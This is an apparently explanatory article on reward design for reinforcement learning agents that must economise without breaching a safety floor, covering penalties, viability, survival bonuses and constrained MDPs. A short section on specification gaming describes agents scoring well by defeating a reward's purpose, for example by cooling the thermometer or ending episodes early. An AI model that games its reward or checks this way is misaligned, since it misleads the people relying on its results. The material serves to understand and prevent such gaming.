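# Reward design for reinforcement learning agents that must be efficient without falling below a survival floor

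## What "efficient, but never below the floor" asks of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used the method for games, robots, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Many of these jobs require the agent to use as little as possible of something (energy, money, time, computation) while never letting something vital drop below a set level. For example, a walking robot should save its battery but must not fall, and a machine room should use little electricity but must not overheat. These demands conflict because maintaining a margin of safety usually takes more of the resource the agent is meant to save.

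The standard description divides time into steps. At each step, the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the room's temperature and the load on the machines. The agent takes an action, such as setting a fan speed. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the process is called a Markov decision process. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Once it reaches a terminal state, the agent receives no more reward.

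The agent's target is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives the example that at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The overview also describes discounting as equivalent to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the run stops at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.95 therefore plans about 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. The choice of γ matters for a survival floor because at γ = 0.99 a disaster 500 steps away weighs less than one per cent of what it would weigh now, so even an agent that optimises perfectly can be almost indifferent to it.

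### The efficiency term, the floor and the viable set

The efficiency term is the part of the reward that encourages the agent to use less of a resource, and it is usually simple to write. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) trains a policy to decide when to run an expensive simulator. Each call to the simulator subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and each step without a call subtracts nothing.

The floor is a minimum level of some vital quantity, or a condition, that must hold at every step; any step on which it does not hold is a breach. A ceiling on temperature or pressure can be restated as a floor on the remaining margin. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, list torque limits in robot arms, altitude corridors for drones, dose limits in radiotherapy and voltage bands in power grids, and note that exceeding a torque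 limit even once can damage the hardware irreversibly. Unlike efficiency, which comes in degrees, the floor either holds or does not. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, reduce safety to a damage signal of 0 or 1, and argue that this makes the safe actions easier to find than the best action.

However, checking the floor one step at a time is not enough. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 56 metres to stop. If it is travelling at that speed 40 metres from a wall it cannot steer around, it is still intact but can no longer avoid a crash.

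The viable set contains every state from which some course of action can keep the agent from ever falling below the floor. The car left this set 16 metres ago. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that calls this set the viability kernel. A suitable controller can keep the system inside the set indefinitely, but once the system is outside, it will fail within finite time whatever the controller does. If a rule forbids only those actions that breach the floor immediately, the agent can therefore leave the viable set and later reach a state where no permitted action remains.

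An agent that must economise is limited by the edge of the viable set, which can lie well short of the floor. Suppose a cooling plant takes ten minutes to reach full power, and the room warms by half a degree a minute until then. If the plant is idle and the room is less than five degrees below its limit, the room will exceed that limit even if the plant starts immediately. A plant that started faster would enlarge the viable set without moving the floor, and would let the controller save more energy.

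Chance makes viability harder to define. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) counts a state as viable only if some policy avoids failure at all times with probability one. Under this strict definition, no state is viable if a gust of wind could topple the robot from any position, however rarely. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more loosely treats a state as lost when failure within a fixed horizon is highly probable under any controls. Under either definition, the agent may not know at the start which states are viable. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) proposes learning a measure of safety, roughly the quantity of available actions that keep the system viable.

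### Four meanings of "hard"

People use "hard constraint" to mean different things, and Bista (2026) warns in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that papers on safe reinforcement learning often solve different problems under one name. Let N be the number of breaches in one run. Four demands are worth distinguishing.

| Demand | Condition | What it still tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-count limit | the average of N is at most d | breaches, if they are few on average |
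| Breach-probability limit | the probability that N is 1 or more is at most δ | a small share of runs with breaches, however many each contains |
| No breach ever | the probability that N is 1 or more is zero for the finished policy | breaches during training |
| No breach even in training | N is zero in every run from the first training step | nothing |

The expected-count limit is among the most popular constraints. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is because a running count of costs, here breaches, has the same mathematical form as a return, so existing algorithms need little change. The usual framework, the constrained Markov decision process, counts these costs separately from reward. Limiting the expected count also limits the probability of a breach, because the chance of at least one breach can never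 exceed the expected number of breaches. If runs average 0.01 breaches, at most one run in a hundred contains any.

The guarantee does not hold in reverse. A policy that fails in only one run out of a hundred, but then stays in breach for 50 steps, averages half a breach per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same general point that a well-chosen cost limit can imply the probability limit, but the two formulations are not equivalent. They coincide when the first breach ends the run, since N can then only be 0 or 1.

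Standard formulations discount costs as they discount rewards, so at γ = 0.95 a breach at step 100 counts as about 0.006 of a breach. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the discounted count as "essentially" the probability of failure, which is reasonable for short runs but badly wrong for long ones. A probability limit also needs a stated run length, because a risk of one in a thousand per step becomes a 63 per cent risk over a thousand steps.

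The right kind of constraint depends on what happens when it is breached. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive cost budget is the wrong target where any breach is a catastrophe. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases such as collisions, aircraft attitude and grid voltage, because enforcing them requires an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. It finds softer constraints adequate in simulation, for preferences, and for lapses that the system can recover from, such as a slight overshoot in speed. One machine may need several kinds of constraint at once. In Bista's example of a drone that relays network traffic, collision avoidance has to hold at every moment, the limit on signal delay is statistical, and the battery reserve applies to the mission as a whole.

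### What an agent can learn only by breaching

A limit on the expected number of breaches, a limit on the probability of a breach and a ban on all breaches each apply to the finished policy. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the dangers and learns only from its own experience must breach the floor to learn how to satisfy any of them. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

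Castellano and colleagues worked out how much breaching this takes in a setting like a row of slot machines, some of which cause damage. The learner drops each machine the first time it does harm, so it never drops a harmless one. If a machine does harm with probability μ per pull, the learner needs 1/μ pulls on average to detect this. The expected number of pulls on dangerous machines is therefore finite, at most the sum of 1/μ over all of them. But machines that rarely do harm stay in play longest, and one that does harm once in a thousand pulls stays for a thousand pulls on average.

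A tolerant floor can take more breaches to learn than a strict one. Under a zero-tolerance rule, a single harmful pull is enough to rule out a machine. If the designer allows a small rate of damage, the learner has to see a machine fail repeatedly before it can use a statistical test to judge whether the machine's rate is over the limit, and it will sometimes discard an acceptable machine. These breaches can happen in a simulator without real damage, provided that the simulator resembles the real system near the floor.

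An agent that must never breach the floor, even in training, can't do any of this, so its knowledge has to come from somewhere else. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls the goal "an impossible task" without prior knowledge. Its algorithm assumes a starting area known to be safe, a known map of where each action leads, and a safety value that changes gradually from place to place. The agent measures the value where it already stands safely and extrapolates. If the value there is at least 6 units above the floor, allowing for noise, and can fall by no more than 2 units per metre, then everything within 3 metres is safe. The agent goes to a new place only if it can get there and back through places it has already cleared, so it never enters a safe spot with no safe way out. Turchetta and colleagues prove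 that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach without a breach, but the proof does not hold if the safety value can change abruptly, as at an unsuspected cliff edge.

Outside knowledge can take other forms. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) has a user label invented trajectories, and its reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe states in the test data although the agent had visited none of them in training. The comparison methods could only get labels for states the agent had actually visited. Because it rarely visited unsafe ones, these methods learned little about the danger and produced agents that crashed often once deployed. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) relies on a safety policy trained beforehand, and traces most of its remaining failures to regions that the pretraining had covered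 too thinly. Learning purely from recorded data avoids breaches in training, as Wachi and colleagues point out, because the agent never interacts with the system, but the information about what is unsafe must then be in data that someone else collected.

### A cooling controller with two settings

The conflict can be calculated for a simple controller that runs a machine room. On each step, the controller picks one of two settings and receives a reward of 1 minus the effort used. Careful uses effort 0.5, so it earns 0.5 a step, and never overheats the room. Lean uses effort 0.1, so it earns 0.9 a step, but has a 0.05 probability of overheating the room on each step. Overheating ends the run. The controller keeps its reward for that step but earns nothing afterwards.

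The floor is the requirement that the room not overheat, and the efficiency term is the subtracted effort. The constant 1 is a survival bonus for each step on which the system is still running. Overheating carries no separate penalty, so the controller loses only the rewards it would have received later.

The example is much simplified. The room is either "running" or "overheated", with no temperature, so the controller gets no warning before the room overheats. Every running state is viable because Careful is always available. A rule that forbids any breach permits only Careful, but a limit on the expected number of breaches or the probability of a breach may allow some steps of Lean. A controller with no prior knowledge can learn the danger of Lean only by overheating the room. Which setting earns the larger return depends on the discount factor.

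### Gaming, degenerate behaviour and the evidence for them

Specification gaming is scoring well on the reward or constraint as written while defeating its purpose. For example, a controller might cool the thermometer and let the machines overheat. Degenerate behaviour is a useless policy, such as standing still or ending the episode immediately, that is optimal or locally optimal under the reward as written.

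Until its designers added a penalty for unfinished runs, the simulator-calling agent could have earned the highest possible return, zero, by never calling the simulator and never finishing its task. *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2023) describes a pendulum task in which every step has a negative reward. A policy that applies no torque triggers an early stop and so outscores one that balances the pole. Anyone watching this policy can see that it is useless, but a policy that games its specification can do well on every metric the designer chose to track.

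Two of the four kinds of evidence on this are theory and controlled experiments. Theory can establish what an ideal optimiser would do under stated assumptions, but not that a trained network comes close to that ideal. Massiani and colleagues, for instance, leave approximation errors out of their analysis. Controlled experiments change one thing, such as the size of a penalty, and hold the rest fixed. They can therefore identify a cause, but only in the environments tested, which are often simulators where a breach does no real harm.

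Observing systems in operation can show whether a floor held for months under real conditions. It seldom shows why, because backup controls and human operators usually work alongside the agent, and nobody runs the same plant twice with different rewards. Case reports prove that a failure can happen and often reveal the mechanism, but they can't show how often it happens. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that most known cases of gaming were discovered after training or deployment, when somebody noticed that a system had taken an unintended shortcut, and there is no count of the systems that nobody checked.

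## Theory: putting the floor into the reward

A designer can write a survival floor into a single reward in three ways. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount when the agent breaches the floor. Termination ends the episode at the breach, so the agent loses all later reward. A survival bonus, such as the constant 1 in the machine-room controller's reward, increases what the agent loses when an episode ends. Many designs use all three.

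The best argument for this approach is that the task remains an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can train on it without tracking a second quantity or needing a model of the machine. Massiani and colleagues note that engineers often run controllers trained with penalties on real systems. They also cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm designed for constraints. But the designer must still choose the size of the penalty or bonus, and the right size depends on details that are easy to overlook.

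### Penalty thresholds in the cooling example

The machine-room controller shows how much these details matter. Careful earns 0.5 on every step forever, so its return is 0.5/(1 − γ). Lean earns 0.9 per step and keeps running after each step with probability 0.95, so its return V satisfies V = 0.9 + 0.95γV, which gives V = 0.9/(1 − 0.95γ).

At γ = 0.95, Careful is worth 10 and Lean 9.23, so termination alone makes Careful the better choice and the designer needs no penalty. At γ = 0.9, with the same room and rewards, Careful is worth 5 and Lean 6.21. Lean is now the better choice because the lower discount factor gives less weight to the future rewards that termination would cut off.

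To find the penalty P that reverses this, compare one step of Lean with one step of Careful, with Careful on every step afterwards. Lean gains 0.4 in saved effort. With probability 0.05 it costs P plus the discounted value of the lost future, which is γ × 5 = 4.5. Careful is better when

0.4 < 0.05 × (P + 4.5), so P > 8 − 4.5 = 3.5.

The 8 is the effort Lean saves per breach, since it saves 0.4 a step and overheats the room once every 20 steps on average. The 4.5 is the future reward the agent already loses when a breach ends the episode. At γ = 0.95 that loss is 9.5, which is more than the 8, so the threshold is below zero.

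Suppose the designer leaves out the survival bonus and writes the reward as minus effort. This subtracts 1 from the reward at every step under both settings. At γ = 0.9, Careful is now worth −5 and Lean −0.69. Every step brings a negative reward, so Lean scores higher partly because it ends the run sooner. The future lost when a run ends now has negative value, which raises the threshold to 8 + 4.5 = 12.5.

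| Reward per step | γ | Careful | Lean | Penalty needed for Careful to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − effort | 0.95 | 10 | 9.23 | none |
| 1 − effort | 0.9 | 5 | 6.21 | above 3.5 |
| −effort | 0.9 | −5 | −0.69 | above 12.5 |
| −effort | 0.95 | −10 | −1.03 | above 17.5 |

A higher discount factor helps keep the agent above the survival floor when continuing to run earns positive reward, but makes falling below it more attractive when running earns only negative reward. At γ = 0.9, each unit of survival bonus per step lowers the minimum penalty needed to keep the agent above the floor by 9, so a bonus of 1.4 per step would make the penalty unnecessary.

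### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues ask when this works in general. Their constrained problem is to find the policy with the highest return among those that never fail. Their penalised problem allows every policy but subtracts a penalty p at failure. They prove that there is a finite threshold p* above which every optimal policy of the penalised problem is also safe and optimal for the constrained one.

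The proof compares states inside and outside the viable set. An agent that leaves this set may still collect rewards before it fails. Let T be the longest time it can put off the failure, R the largest reward available per step outside the set, and V_min the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any viable state. Let D be the largest reward on any step that does not end in the viable set, minus the smallest reward on a step that does. Staying is certain to be better than leaving when p is above

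p* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + D/γ − V_min] / γ^T.

The first term is the most the agent can collect before it fails, the second covers the step on which it leaves, and the third is what it gives up by leaving. The penalty may arrive T steps late, and dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting over that delay.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards, deterministic dynamics and an upper limit on T. It also assumes that failure ends the run, although a larger penalty covers runs that continue. Under these conditions, a penalty above the threshold doesn't reduce performance, because an optimal agent that starts in a viable state never incurs it. Doubling the penalty changes only the values of states that the agent never enters. The designer doesn't need to know the viable set in advance. A designer who sets every reward to zero and keeps any positive penalty can identify the viable set from the resulting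 values, which are negative exactly where failure is unavoidable.

### What raises the threshold

The delay before failure has the strongest effect. Because the cooling plant takes ten minutes to reach full power, a room can be certain to overheat almost ten minutes before it does. If the controller acts once a minute, T is about 10, and at γ = 0.9 dividing by γ^T multiplies the threshold by 2.9. If it acts every six seconds with the same γ, T is about 100 and the factor is 38,000. Raising γ to about 0.99 to match the shorter steps brings the factor back to 2.9.

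Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the formula gives the exact minimum penalty. A robot on a shelf receives −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and +1 while it is falling off the edge. With their settings, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and about 295 if it takes five. They conclude that designers should penalise the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable, such as leaving the shelf, instead of waiting for the robot to hit the ground.

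The penalty threshold also rises when the agent can earn reward outside the viable set or when safe behaviour reduces its reward. In the second example, a simplified satellite at γ = 0.6 must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 for resting at the target point, any positive penalty is enough. If the designer gives 1 whenever the satellite is near the target height, whatever its speed, the threshold is 111, because the satellite can collect that reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. If the designer instead subtracts reward for thrust and high speed, the threshold is 136. This last reward is an efficiency term, and until the penalty is large enough, it makes some safe states worth less than some states where failure is unavoidable.

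A survival bonus counteracts this. Adding b to the reward of every step before the run ends raises the value of safe states by b/(1 − γ), and raises the return an agent can collect before failing by less. In the formula for p*, the two changes together lower the threshold by bγ/(1 − γ) for any T. At γ = 0.9 that is 9 per unit of bonus, the same as in the machine room.

### Chance and tolerated risk

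The theorem doesn't cover the machine room, because Lean overheats it only by chance. A finite penalty is still enough there, but only because the controller has two settings. The penalty needed to rule out Lean grows as breaches become rarer. If Lean overheated the room on one step in 100 instead of one in 20, it would save 40 units of effort per breach, and at γ = 0.9 the threshold would rise from 3.5 to 35.5. If the controller instead had a dial that saved an amount x of effort at a risk of x² per step, the saving per breach would be 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks. For any finite penalty, some small setting of the dial would therefore still be worth the risk.

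Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to noisy systems in which some policy can avoid failure regardless of the noise. Where no such policy exists, they expect penalties to harm performance and suggest a limit on risk instead.

However, a penalty can't reliably enforce a limit on risk. Suppose the operator of the machine room would accept Lean on one step in ten. At γ = 0.9 and a penalty of exactly 3.5, both settings are worth 5, and so is every mixture of them. With a lower penalty, always choosing Lean is best, and with a higher one, always choosing Careful is best, so no penalty makes the operator's mixture the only optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues give a two-state example with the same structure, in which the correct policy takes the unsafe action a tenth of the time. Only a penalty of 10 makes that policy optimal, but it makes constant failure optimal too. A ban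 on all breaches avoids the problem because it leaves an ordinary task confined to the viable set, where a deterministic policy can be optimal.

### Policies that keep some randomness

Many widely used algorithms, including soft actor-critic, reward the agent for acting randomly as well as for doing the task. They add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, to keep the agent exploring. The temperature, α, sets the size of this bonus. The optimal policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value. Since the exponential is never zero, every action has some probability of being chosen, including those that lead out of the viable set.

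No finite penalty can therefore make such a policy fully safe. *Viability of Future Actions* proves a weaker guarantee, called δ-safety. For any δ above zero, there is a finite penalty beyond which the policy gives each action that leaves the viable set a probability of at most δ. The policy can also be made arbitrarily close to the best randomised policy that respects the floor. A large enough penalty makes the policy's most likely action safe in every viable state, so an engineer can train the randomised policy and then deploy a version that always takes the most likely action.

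The penalty has to grow with the temperature α. For an unsafe action to be a thousand times less likely than a safe one, its value must be lower by α × ln 1000, or about 6.9α. δ limits the risk only on each step, not over a whole run.

An entropy bonus also helps because it tends to keep the policy away from the floor, where fewer actions are safe. If one of four actions is unsafe, a safe policy can choose among only three, which lowers its maximum entropy from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 3 = 1.10 and makes the bonus smaller near the floor.

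### The sign of the reward

In a process that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the ranking of policies, because each gains the same total. If an action can end the process, the constant is added only for the steps taken before it ends, so the ranking can change.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses death for an ideal agent that knows its environment exactly. It defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and proves that an agent that maximises expected reward treats death just like a state that gives zero reward forever. Death is therefore the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. If all rewards are zero or more and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action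 that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

The two results cover only certain, immediate death. When death is merely possible, positive rewards do not guarantee that an agent will avoid the risk. In the machine room at γ = 0.9, every reward for "1 minus effort" is positive, yet the ideal controller still chooses Lean. An agent avoids a risk only if the reward from staying alive is large enough to outweigh what taking the risk would save.

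Martin and colleagues also study AIXI, a theoretical agent that has to learn about its environment by updating its beliefs on what it observes. As it survives, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, whatever the true risk. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between a model with a 5 per cent risk of death per step and an otherwise identical model with none. After surviving 50 steps, it favours the safe model by 13 to 1. Only its own death could count against that belief, and it can't learn from that. Training in episodes avoids the problem because the training program records each failure and starts the agent again. A system that learns during a single continuous run has no such record.

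### Why "1 minus effort" already pays for survival

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove exactly what the difference between "1 minus effort" and "minus effort" means, for any reward with a constant added.

Let S_t be 1 if the system is running at step t and 0 if it has stopped, and let f_t be the effort on that step. The expected return is then

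E[Σ γ^t S_t(1 − f_t)] = E[Σ γ^t S_t] − E[Σ γ^t S_t f_t].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ turns the weights into (1 − γ)γ^t, which add up to 1 and can therefore serve as the probabilities of drawing steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first term on the right is then the probability that the system is still running at a step drawn this way, and the second is the discounted effort. Replacing the 1 in the reward with a constant κ would only multiply this survival probability by κ.

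In the machine room, Careful has a survival probability of 1. At γ = 0.9, Lean's is 0.1/0.145 = 0.69. That is 0.31 lower than Careful's, but Lean saves 0.43 of effort, so it ranks higher. At γ = 0.95, Lean's survival probability is 0.51. The difference is now 0.49 and the effort saved is 0.45, so Careful ranks higher. Milosevic and colleagues count steps slightly differently, withholding the reward for the step on which the run ends. This lowers Lean's return by 5 per cent and doesn't change the ranking.

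The theorem also connects the survival bonus to constrained optimisation. Suppose a designer wants the highest reward subject to a survival probability of at least ρ. The usual method adds a penalty for falling short, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, for any fixed multiplier η, this penalty is equivalent to adding η to every reward. Training can raise η until the constraint holds, but the designer doesn't need to adjust it if the bonus already in the reward produces enough survival, as Milosevic and colleagues found for their simulated walkers.

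Their method also allows partial termination. A breach can multiply the current reward and the discount factor by a number between 0 and 1, with smaller numbers for deeper breaches. A slight breach then removes only part of the future reward. The machine doesn't have to stop, because the termination can exist solely in the calculation of the return.

The survival probability in this theorem is still much weaker than a floor. With discounting at γ = 0.9, a policy that always fails at step 50 scores almost as well as one that never fails. The survival probability also does not limit the total amount of breaching. Milosevic and colleagues show that even in a two-state problem, it can stay fixed while the expected total cost of breaches grows without limit.

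### A reward from the logarithm of survival probability

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from survival itself and works out what the reward should be. The aim is to maximise the probability of staying alive through a whole run of T steps. Along any given path, this is the probability of surviving the first step times the probability of surviving the second, and so on. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up and does not multiply them, but a logarithm turns a product into a sum. This gives the reward

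r_t = log P(alive at the next step, given the current state).

With the logarithm of the survival probability as the reward, a state with a 99 per cent chance of survival gives −0.01, one with 50 per cent gives −0.69, and one with 0.1 per cent gives −6.9. The penalty grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and the designer does not have to set its size. In Yoshida's test world, a robot's chance of survival follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when its battery is at 60 per cent. The logarithm turns that curve into a reward of −(E − 60)²/1000, where E is the battery level. This gives the robot an incentive to recharge long before the battery is empty.

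However, maximising this reward is not quite the same as maximising survival. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the expected return is a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability. Suppose one policy is certain to survive half of all runs and has a 0.5 probability of surviving each of the others. It survives 75 per cent of the time overall and has an expected return of −0.35. A policy with a 0.74 probability of surviving each run has a higher expected return, −0.30, although it dies slightly more often.

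The derivation assumes that the agent knows its chance of survival in every state and that this chance is never zero. It also contains no efficiency term. A designer who adds one has to decide how much effort a given amount of log-probability is worth, a choice that the logarithm had removed.

Ending the episode at death is risky with this reward, because every reward is zero or less. A hundred steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of survival, add up to −5.1, while one step with a 1 per cent chance gives −4.6. The agent would therefore score higher by taking the nearly fatal step. Yoshida's derivation avoids this by summing over all T steps whether or not the agent has died.

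### Efficiency on a task that has to end

In tasks with a goal, an agent can fail by doing nothing as well as by breaching the floor. For such tasks, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, build the reward from four parts: a bonus *a* for reaching the goal, a guidance reward for getting closer, a penalty *P* for a breach, and a penalty of *w* per unit of cost. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaches the floor or hits a time limit.

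Let τ be the most effort that a policy known to meet every constraint can use. Ni and colleagues prove that, without discounting or noise, the reward has the right optimum if P > a, w < a/τ and the guidance reward is zero. A policy that reaches the goal safely can keep its total effort penalty below a, so its return is positive. A policy that never reaches the goal gets zero at most, and one that breaches the floor on the step that reaches the goal gets a − P, which is negative. The best policy is therefore the one that reaches the goal safely with the least effort. The condition on w limits the weight on efficiency, because if the effort penalty exceeded the goal reward, the agent would do best by standing still.

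To find τ, Ni and colleagues train the agents to finish as fast as possible, first without the safety constraint and then with it. They train the agents to economise only after that. They tested the scheme on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the version that minimised time, their formula gave a penalty of about 12.5. A penalty of 1.25 led to more collisions. A penalty of 125 prevented collisions, but the agents failed to cover the landmarks more often and took longer. According to the theorem, the larger penalty should have done no harm. The comparison used only three random seeds, but it shows that large penalties can worsen the policies agents learn, an effect outside the scope of a theorem about optimal policies.

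### An optimal policy, a known threshold and a detected breach

All the penalty thresholds above assume an optimal policy, but trained agents fall short of one. Most also represent their values with neural networks, where updating one state's value also changes the values of others. A large penalty outside the viable set can therefore distort the values inside it. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not apply in this case, and leave open whether any finite penalty is enough. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because larger ones can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems.

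Following that advice requires knowing the threshold. The formula for p* depends on the longest delay before failure and the worst return of the best safe policy, and a designer who knew that return would already have solved much of the problem. Ni and colleagues estimate their version from simpler training runs, but only for systems without noise. In most projects, designers can use the formulas to see which changes raise the threshold, but they still have to find the penalty itself by trial and error.

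Finally, the penalty or termination has to happen when the breach does. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022), the signal comes from an outside observer, such as an operator who takes over a data centre's cooling system. The observer adds up costs the agent cannot see, and becomes more likely to stop it as they grow. The agent can estimate these costs, since steps without an intervention are also evidence. But Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the estimates are poor when the observer almost never intervenes or is almost certain to. If the chance of a stop is 0.25 per cent, one more unit of cost raises it to only 0.67 per cent, and the agent needs many runs to notice the difference. A floor is therefore hard to learn from interventions if operators rarely have to make them.

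Missed breaches also move the thresholds. Suppose the machine room's sensor detects only half of all overheating, and the controller keeps running and earning reward after the rest. Lean's effective risk then falls from 0.05 to 0.025. At γ = 0.95, its return rises from 9.23 to 12.2, well above Careful's 10, and a designer who needed no penalty before now needs one above 6.5. The return depends only on the probability of overheating multiplied by the probability of detection, so halving the chance of detection raises it exactly as much as halving the risk.

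## Theory: keeping the floor as a separate constraint

The penalty that keeps the machine room cool changes with the discount factor, the survival bonus and the reliability of the sensor. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) doesn't require the designer to set this price in advance. It counts breaches separately from reward and puts a limit on them. Eitan Altman gave the framework its standard treatment in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Let c_t be the cost at step t, here 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and let d be the limit. The task is then to

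maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

The main argument for this formulation is that people can state a limit more easily than they can say how much each violation should count against the reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the weight a designer gives a requirement has no simple relation to how well the trained policy meets it. Tuning the weights can therefore be as hard as solving the learning problem. The machine room's operator may know that one overheated room in ten is tolerable without knowing how many units of effort it is worth spending to prevent one.

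This argument works only if the operator understands the quantity being limited. The standard CMDP limits discounted breaches, which are harder to interpret than they seem.

### What a limit of 0.1 permits

At γ = 0.9, Lean's expected discounted breaches C satisfy C = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 × C, which gives C = 0.345. Lean always overheats the room eventually, but C is well below 1 because discounting gives late breaches little weight. Suppose the operator sets the limit at 0.1.

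| Policy | Discounted breaches | Return | Rooms that eventually overheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful always | 0 | 5 | none |
| Lean for 2 steps, then Careful | 0.093 | 5.32 | 10% |
| Careful for 12 steps, then Lean | 0.097 | 5.34 | all |
| Lean in 29% of deployments, Careful in the rest | 0.1 | 5.35 | 29% |
| Lean on a random 22% of steps | 0.1 | 5.35 | all |
| Lean always | 0.345 | 6.21 | all |

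Every policy except the last meets the limit, but the share of rooms that eventually overheat ranges from none to all. The policy that starts with 12 careful steps postpones the danger until discounting gives it little weight.

The highest return within the limit is 5.35. The operator can reach it by running Lean in 29 per cent of deployments, all of which eventually overheat, or by choosing between Lean and Careful at random on each step, which overheats every room. These two policies are equivalent in the CMDP because they have the same expected discounted numbers of steps, 2.0 on Lean and 7.1 on Careful. If the operator counted breaches without discounting, only the first two policies in the table would meet a limit of 0.1.

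### Adjusting the price during training

Most algorithms for CMDPs turn the limit back into a price, but one that changes during training. They use the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ[C(π) − d],

where V(π) is the policy's return, C(π) is its expected cost and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, so λ acts as a penalty.

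Training alternates between two updates. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, give a common version. The policy update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here Q is the action's expected future reward minus λ times its expected future cost, and η is the step size. The multiplier update is

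λ_new = max(0, λ + η[C(π) − d]).

The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

In the machine room, Lean returns 1.207 more than Careful and causes 0.345 more discounted breaches. The two score equally at λ = 1.207/0.345 = 3.5, which is also the penalty threshold. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 1, and each policy update immediately picks the best setting for the current λ. Lean exceeds the limit by 0.245, so λ rises by that amount each round and passes 3.5 after 15 rounds. The agent then switches to Careful, and λ falls by 0.1 each round. After two rounds λ is below 3.5 again, and the agent returns to Lean.

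This cycle repeats forever, with one round of Lean after every two or three rounds of Careful. In the long run, the agent uses Lean in 29 per cent of rounds. Its average over all rounds is therefore the best policy within the limit, but the agent does not use that policy in any single round.

When the policy changes gradually, the swings get larger. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) ran such a method for 400,000 rounds on a small problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In one cycle, the penalty weight passed the switching point at about round 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000. In between, the weight kept rising and the agent kept violating the constraint.

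Two well-known algorithms change different parts of this procedure. Constrained policy optimisation, introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, searches at each update for the small policy change that most improves the reward among those predicted to respect the limit. It doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next. Reward-constrained policy optimisation, by Tessler and colleagues, keeps the multiplier but uses it as a penalty weight in the reward, so the agent can learn from one combined signal.

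Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied PID control to the problem in 2020. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past excesses. PID control adds a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, so the multiplier can react before the total has built up. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee of optimality or safety for any of the three.

### Why the price and the limit give the same value

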